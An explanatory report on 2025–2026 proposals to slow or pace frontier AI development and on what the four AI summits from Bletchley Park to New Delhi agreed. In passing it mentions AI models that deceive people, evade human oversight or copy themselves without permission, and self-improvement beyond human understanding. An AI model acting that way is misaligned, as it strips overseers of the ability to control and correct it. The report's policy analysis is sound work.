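# International coordination on frontier AI: the proposals of 2025 and 2026 to pace development, and the record of the AI summits

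## What it means to pace AI development, and who would have to agree

Pacing AI development means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems grow, without stopping all development. Governments have discussed the risks of these systems at a series of summits since 2023. In that time researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some leading AI companies have proposed that states agree to slow, cap or halt development. No binding agreement to do so exists. Supporters argue that AI is improving faster than its developers can learn to control it. Opponents fear that a slowdown would give up great benefits or let a rival take the lead, and some think the danger is exaggerated.

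### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 defined the frontier in March 2023, but it stopped being a frontier model long ago.

Developers train such a model by running an enormous computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

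A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule can be fairly mild. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must do extra testing and reporting. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose a much stricter rule that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, only four give a figure, and their outright bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

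Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do much of the research that produces their more capable successors. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describing it as a spectrum. At one end, a model writes code for filtering data, as models have done for years. At the other, which Amodei calls "full" self-improvement, a model builds its successor and that successor builds the next, without any human intervening in the process or understanding it.

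Companies are somewhere in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Humans also still had a clear advantage in choosing which problems to work on. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites research by the same writers to dispute the idea that self-improving software will end in an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If that research is right, the worst case won't happen, but developers could still lose track of systems that change faster than anyone can test them.

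### From the pause letter of 2023 to the calls of 2026

The demand for a slowdown first drew wide attention on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. In its newsletter, the institute named the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as supporters.

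No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. In December Google introduced Gemini, with benchmark scores above GPT-4's. The letter was not binding, and a lab that stopped alone would have let its competitors get ahead.

Amodei (2026) raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking what anyone would have done with the extra time from a pause in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents in the world, and they were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. He thinks studying the dangers of advanced AI on such models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so researchers would now learn something useful from a year or two of delay.

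Amodei's objection has some merit, since research on deceptive agents does need agents that can deceive. But he is an interested party, because his company was among those the signatories asked to stop, and his objection covers only part of what they wanted. They also asked for new regulators, a working system of audits and a way to track large computing clusters, none of which had to wait for better models. In September 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) still described the science of verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, as nascent.

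The main change by 2026 was the evidence of AI self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. Employees of frontier companies also joined the demand, and 1,386 of them have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown.

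### Red lines, pacing, a pause and a halt

People who want to "slow AI down" may want quite different things, and a government could accept one of them and reject the rest.

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states would prohibit outright, whatever the pace of development. For instance, states could forbid any AI system from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, while still allowing labs to train larger models.

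Pacing limits the speed of AI development but not its direction. Amodei insists that it does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align each model, which means getting it to act as its developers intend, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. One form of pacing is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build the next one. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though with wide uncertainty. The companies also have not settled what a limit should measure. In December 2026, Kaplan was still weighing the merits and drawbacks of one candidate, a score for how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training (*Measuring model capabilities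 for pacing the frontier*).

A temporary pause stops the work for a while, as the signatories of 2023 wanted. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic held that a pause made sense only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for labs elsewhere to stop, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely.

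An indefinite halt bans work that advances frontier AI capabilities until certain conditions are met, with no set end date. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The statement now has 134,015 signatures. The signatories would lift the prohibition only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues, who have drafted a treaty for such a halt, think it could last decades.

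On its own, a fixed ceiling on training compute would pace AI development rather than halt it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that progress would continue because better data and algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into the algorithms themselves, a far more intrusive measure than counting chips. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on theirs and also limits research that would make the ceiling less effective.

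### Whose consent matters

Companies would act first, since they could start immediately. Amodei's plan has three steps, each requiring more parties to agree. A single company can admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries can then set common limits, and democratic governments can finally seek terms with authoritarian ones. The second step is already proving difficult. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, that some company heads bristled at the suggestion that they could not ensure safety on their own. Leicht and Singer warn that a single major developer outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before. Competitors that agree to hold back may also break antitrust law, which is meant to stop rivals from colluding.

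The United States is important because most of the leading companies are based there. Its government could remove the legal obstacles and turn an industry agreement into law, so that no company could drop out. President Trump had indicated by mid-September 2026 that he was not interested, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

China matters because it is closest behind the United States in AI. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six. The more time safety research needs, the more a slowdown depends on China's cooperation. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years and that a deal with China is therefore probably unavoidable. Even a one-year slowdown would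 outlast a seven-month lead unless the United States can widen its lead, and Amodei does want to keep US controls on chip exports. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering. Singer attributes this to the present rivalry and thinks the position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

An agreement between the two would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. The European Union has a large market and a law that already applies to any company selling frontier models there. The United Kingdom is home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading labs, and has a state institute that tests advanced models.

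The firms in the chip supply chain could make an agreement enforceable against states that never signed it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the most advanced factories depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. The authorities in Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have more influence than the size of their own AI industries would suggest. *The Closing Window* proposes that states track chip production closely enough to ensure that new chips reach only monitored data centres.

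Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside such facilities. The H100 is a common Nvidia chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so 16 chips at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What they could sign

Governments and companies can record an agreement in several kinds of instrument, and the differences are mostly about what happens when someone breaks it.

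| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Nobody in law; signatories give a political promise | When governments endorse it | Criticism from other governments and the public |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody in law; the company or state that makes it gives its word | On the date that party announces | Damage to its reputation |
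| Technical standard | Organisations that adopt it, or that must follow it under a law or contract | When an organisation adopts it, or when the law or contract applies | Loss of a certificate, or a penalty under the law or contract |
| Binding treaty | The states that ratify it | When the states specified in its text have ratified | Sanctions, or referral to the UN Security Council |

A joint declaration is the easiest kind of agreement to obtain. Representatives of 20 countries and the EU signed one in late September 2026. It called for humans to keep direction and control of AI. The United States and China did not sign it.

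Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has made the same promise, as Huamani reported. These evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. The promises are voluntary, so either company could withdraw its own.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, and auditors certify organisations that comply. Pacing has no equivalent standard. Leicht and Singer note that the industry has yet to decide whether "paced" development should refer to what models can do, how computing power is allocated, or how a company divides its resources between serving current models and building new ones.

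A binding treaty on AI might work much like the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970 after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states ratified it. A party may withdraw if it gives notice and names the extraordinary events that led to its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal, but according to Finke the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate.

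Finke considers such exits a central problem for any AI treaty. If the text has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally permits withdrawal only when all parties consent, or when the parties intended a right to leave or the nature of the treaty implies one. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also release a state, under strict conditions. Finke suggests that these might be met if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of overtaking its members. He also expects little material force behind the treaty's duties unless the parties build hardware that lets each of them shut down the others' AI infrastructure. Without such hardware, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

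He would therefore include the terms of exit in the agreement itself. It would set a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume, and it would let parties withdraw on four months' notice. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre, so the remaining parties could respond before anyone outside the agreement caught up.

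## What the four AI summits agreed, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At the four AI summits so far, governments endorsed joint declarations and companies made voluntary commitments. None of the summits tried to produce a binding treaty. For anyone who wants to pace AI development, these texts are still the best record of which dangers governments jointly named and what governments and companies promised to do about them. Companies made the most concrete promise, at Seoul in 2024. The declarations from the two summits since then contain much less about frontier AI.

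### How a summit produces an agreement

The summits have no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership. A government offers to host one, chooses the theme and sends the invitations. This gives the host a lot of influence, because a subject it leaves off the agenda will rarely get into the final text. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists five objectives, all about safety, that the UK published two months before the first summit. France consulted more widely before its summit. According to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers involved more than 700 people and groups in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe a working group on governance that met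 for seven months and included 29 states and seven technology companies.

Officials negotiate the declaration before the leaders arrive. EU member states, for example, began voting on the Paris text on 5 February 2025, five days before that summit opened, and all had approved it by the next evening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). EU officials classed the text as a non-binding instrument. Italy voted in favour but noted that it did not yet know enough about one of the initiatives in the text to decide whether to join it.

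Changes after that point tend to be small. A version of the Paris text dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still has "XX countries" in place of the number of participants. In that version, governments said they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance, but in the final text they only took note of discussions in other forums. The New Delhi text changed even less. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the leaders' session, differs from the published declaration only in spelling, grammar and the missing list of endorsers.

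By the time a president or minister arrives, the main decision left is whether to endorse the summit's text. A government endorses it by letting the host add its name to the list, and no parliament has to ratify the endorsement. A government can also join later, as New Zealand did almost a year after the Bletchley Declaration.

Companies make their pledges in separate documents, usually after talks with the host. The host can also publish a chair's statement summarising the discussions in its own words. Since the other governments don't have to endorse this statement, it can include ideas they would have rejected in the declaration.

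### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended. All 28 countries present and the EU endorsed the summit's declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China among them.

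In the declaration, governments agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse of frontier models or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that the models' most significant capabilities had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". China endorsed this wording but has not endorsed as strong a description of the danger at any later summit in the series. A government that wants to negotiate limits with Beijing can at least cite the declaration's wording as common ground.

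The governments' commitments to address the danger are much vaguer. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". Each government could therefore decide for itself whether any action was appropriate. The governments said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be transparent about their plans. The only date in the declaration is 2024, the year of the next meeting. It contains no compute threshold, no duty to test or report, and no mention of the moratorium demanded in the pause letter that spring.

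China's signature was important, but it was also cheap. A government could sign the declaration and change nothing at home.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies reached a further understanding on testing. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China was not in the group. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants acknowledged that developers and governments must rigorously assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed". Governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries. They also planned to share the results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be available.

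In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before release. This is a stronger commitment than the one in the statement on testing, which lists no tests, sets no deadline, grants no right of access to a model, and does not specify what should happen when a model does badly. A company could give a state institute early access, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway without violating the statement. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do such testing, and the countries present backed a scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio.

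The ideas closest to pacing are in a list of "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed but did not adopt. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous, perhaps those that reached a set level of capability, until their developers proved them safe. This would create "gates" that a model had to pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in a training run, or to set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its operators.

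A system of gates would have paced deployment by making developers wait until they could show their models were safe. If governments had also tested models during training, they might have caught a dangerous one before it was finished. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit, held mostly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) lists the summit's themes as safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the agenda already extended beyond safety.

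Governments endorsed two main texts. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which treats the three themes as related goals. The leaders listed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) represent the same governments that were listed for the testing session at Bletchley. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same leaders supported cooperation in safety research, including between their safety institutes.

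On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A risk threshold, unlike a compute threshold, marks the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without measures to reduce them. Examples included a model that could help someone build or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

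The Seoul ministers' statement comes closer than any other intergovernmental text from the four summits to saying where developers should stop. But it set no thresholds. The ministers agreed to work on proposals before the summit in France and did not promise to adopt them. China endorsed neither the leaders' text nor the ministers'.

Companies made a more definite promise. Sixteen of them, from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Longterm Wiki. They included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More have joined since, and the UK government last updated the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France. They also affirmed existing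 good practices, such as paying people to attack their models in search of weaknesses, protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

The core of the document is eight numbered commitments under three headings, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls outcomes. The first five deal with managing risk, the sixth with accountability inside the company, and the last two with openness to outsiders. In short, the companies promised to:

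1. Assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, take advice from their home governments where appropriate, and monitor how close their models come.
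3. Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by tightening security around it.
4. Decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no measure can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and draw on new science and international standards.
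6. Set up internal rules for carrying out the first five commitments, and assign people and sufficient resources to them.
7. Report publicly on how they are putting the commitments into practice, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share further details with trusted parties such as their home governments.
8. Explain how outsiders, including governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, if they take part at all.

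The fourth commitment matters most here, because it describes a conditional halt. Suppose a company decides that a model poses an intolerable risk if it can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company might train the model to refuse such requests and add a filter to block dangerous answers. If it concludes from further tests that the risk has fallen below the threshold, it can release the model. If nothing works, it has promised to shelve the model, regardless of how much it has spent or what its competitors are doing.

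The company makes every judgement in this sequence itself. It chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Two companies can set different thresholds for the same danger, so one might stop where the other carries on. The commitments also give a company no assurance that its rivals would stop too, the problem that had defeated the pause letter a year earlier.

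Even so, the document was an advance on Bletchley. Leading developers had accepted in principle that some models should not be built, and a Chinese company had agreed to the same text as its American competitors. Each company also had to publish its thresholds by a fixed date, which gave outsiders something specific to check.

### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It called the meeting the AI Action Summit and moved the agenda from safety towards investment and practical uses. The organisers wrote that they wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", and promised a week of demonstrations and 50 projects in the public interest.

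Funding announcements were prominent at the summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Governments and foundations also backed a new platform for public-interest AI. Separately from the main statement, 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, formed a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact, according to the French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

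The organisers had reason to make the change, since few of the countries in Paris had a frontier developer of their own, and many were more worried about being left without access to AI, or about its effects on jobs, than about losing control of it. The British hosts had recorded similar concerns at Bletchley, where participants wanted action on bias, disinformation and inequality alongside the work on frontier risks. But the Paris statement barely mentioned frontier risks.

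Governments list six priorities in the full text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), including wider access to AI, its effects on work, sustainability and international cooperation. They want AI to be "human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In one paragraph, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments that began there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those "to information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. The statement does not contain the word "frontier" or mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. It also has none of the shared thresholds for which ministers had wanted proposals by this summit. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

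The Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 in all. China and India signed, but the United States and the UK refused.

Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He promised that the United States would keep its lead in AI. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised the burden of European rules on American technology companies. He also cautioned governments against partnerships with authoritarian states, which he thought would use the technology to gain a hold over them.

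Vance made a serious argument against safety rules. When a large company asks for them, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Big firms can afford compliance staff and small competitors often can't, so a costly rule may protect the leaders from competition. The objection also applies to pacing, since the companies now calling for limits are already at the frontier. It doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and Vance did not say that all safety concerns were unfounded.

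His speech is the best available guide to the American refusal, but it was not an official explanation, and Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately give one. The administration probably disliked several parts of the text, such as its emphasis on sustainability, gender equality and international governance.

The British government did give reasons. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Reuters that the UK would only join initiatives "that are in the UK's national interest". In an explanation that HCAMag also carried, a government spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of the statement, but thought it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

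If these reasons were sincere, Britain wanted a statement that was tougher on security while the United States wanted less international oversight of any kind, so a revision could hardly have satisfied both.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as gradually broadening from a conversation about existential risk at Bletchley to an exercise centred on AI's "real-world impact". India organised the work around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to computing resources. It also attracted investment, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put at $200 billion.

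The declaration had more endorsers than any earlier one. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026). The United States and the UK endorsed it this time, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran.

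A government could endorse this text while committing itself to almost nothing. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Its practical content is mostly new platforms, charters and handbooks, such as a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy. Governments mostly "take note of" these, a diplomatic phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval. They also promise to respect national sovereignty, and the text contains neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable", the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement. All of this made the text easier for the Trump administration to accept.

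The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The section closest to these subjects is "Secure and Trusted AI", where governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also recognise a shared library of tools and tests for trustworthy AI, which countries may choose to use.

One sentence in that section closely resembles one from Bletchley. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" "remains important". The weaker wording was probably needed to get so many governments, and the United States in particular, to agree. It can't be a response to a smaller danger, because models had become far more capable in the meantime.

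India could reasonably reply that most of its guests had not come to discuss safety. A country without reliable electricity or enough trained engineers has more immediate problems with AI than a model that deceives its developers. A forum that ignored those problems would also lose most of the world's attention, and any global limit on AI would eventually need the support of many such countries. Still, nothing in the New Delhi text helps a government argue for slowing frontier development.

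The companies' pledges changed in the same way. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultural contexts. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian participants. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* adds Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere.

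These pledges may improve safety somewhat. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers tested less, and broader testing could reveal such gaps. Data on how people use AI could also show harms that laboratory tests miss. But neither pledge includes a threshold or any condition under which a company would hold back a model. The pledges did not replace the Seoul commitments, which many of the same companies had already made.

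| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Host | UK | South Korea and UK | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Main theme | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public interest, investment and adoption | Practical benefits and access |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the Canadian list | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February |
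| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed both texts | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Endorsed neither text | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Frontier risks in governments' texts | Potential for "catastrophic" harm | Plan to develop shared thresholds for severe risks | None named | None named |
| Company promises | Support for testing before release | Safety frameworks, and no model whose risks stay above set thresholds | No new joint promise on frontier safety | Data on use, and tests in more languages |

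The growing number of endorsers is a poor measure of progress. Britain invited a small group of countries, all of which endorsed the declaration, whereas participants from over 100 countries came to Paris and only a little over half as many countries signed. The content of the texts is more informative. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but the first left every country free to choose its own response and the second doesn't mention the risks at all. China did not join the agreement at Seoul, where ministers agreed to work towards common thresholds.

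### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss communications office (BAKOM, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin announced the choice in New Delhi. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

Parmelin initially said the meeting would concentrate on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance.

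The official plan that followed in August 2026 is more cautious. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back on the agenda, but the priority covers how AI is used, not how fast companies develop it. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to prepare the summit. It estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda or the political results (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The preparatory events, called the "Road to Geneva", are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

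Many people who have taken part in the preparations want more than another declaration. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace gathered views around a conference in Zurich, and its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) reports "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles without putting them into practice. People who answer such a consultation probably care more about the summits than most, so their views may not be typical.

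Swiss politicians have also pressed for a stronger agenda. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that by early October 2026, members of every parliamentary group were demanding that the summit centre on global AI risks. In November the government opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

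Less than two weeks later, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament and one of the campaigners, was more hopeful. He had helped bring a motion, supported by all the parliamentary groups, that demanded greater ambition and the money to match. He wrote that the government, after hesitating at first, now recommended that parliament accept it. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, wants the summit to lay an international foundation for dealing with extreme AI risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy and for dangerous chemical and biological materials. He also thinks Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become an independent testing body for AI, because developers still do most of the testing of their own models. Geneva, he argues, could become a place where states negotiate rules for the largest AI risks, as Basel is for banking. The Federal Council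 has not adopted any of these proposals as a goal of the summit.

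## What became of the summit promises

Companies and governments mostly kept the summit promises to write documents or set up organisations, but did much worse on those that could have held back a model. Twelve of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments published a safety framework, but the leading developers have since weakened their pledges to pause. Governments founded safety institutes and commissioned a scientific report, but they never agreed the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised to work on.

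| Promise | Was it specific? | Did it have a deadline? | Could outsiders check it? | Did they keep it? | What followed if they didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies would publish safety frameworks | Yes | Yes, the Paris summit | Yes | 12 of 20 did | Criticism and poor ratings |
| Companies would hold back a model if they could not reduce its severe risks | Partly; each company chose its own thresholds | No | Hardly | Outsiders can't tell, but four leading companies weakened their pledges | Criticism, and more recently some legal duties in California and the EU |
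| Governments and companies would test models before release | No | No | Only if someone published the results | In part | Nothing |
| Ministers would work on shared risk thresholds | Partly | Yes, the Paris summit | Yes | No shared thresholds resulted | Nothing |
| Governments would link their safety institutes | No | No | Yes | Yes, though some mandates changed | – |
| Governments would support a scientific report | Yes | Yes, the later summits | Yes | Yes | – |

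### Who published a safety framework

The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a document exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts sixteen original signatories and four that joined later. METR is an American nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks the frameworks. By May 2025, three months after the deadline, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

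Six signatories had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, probably by adding IBM and Samsung to these six. None of the three Chinese signatories had kept it, and the other five companies were from other countries.

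These companies faced few consequences for missing the deadline. In September 2026, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted only twelve developers with a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, confirms that Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral had no public framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

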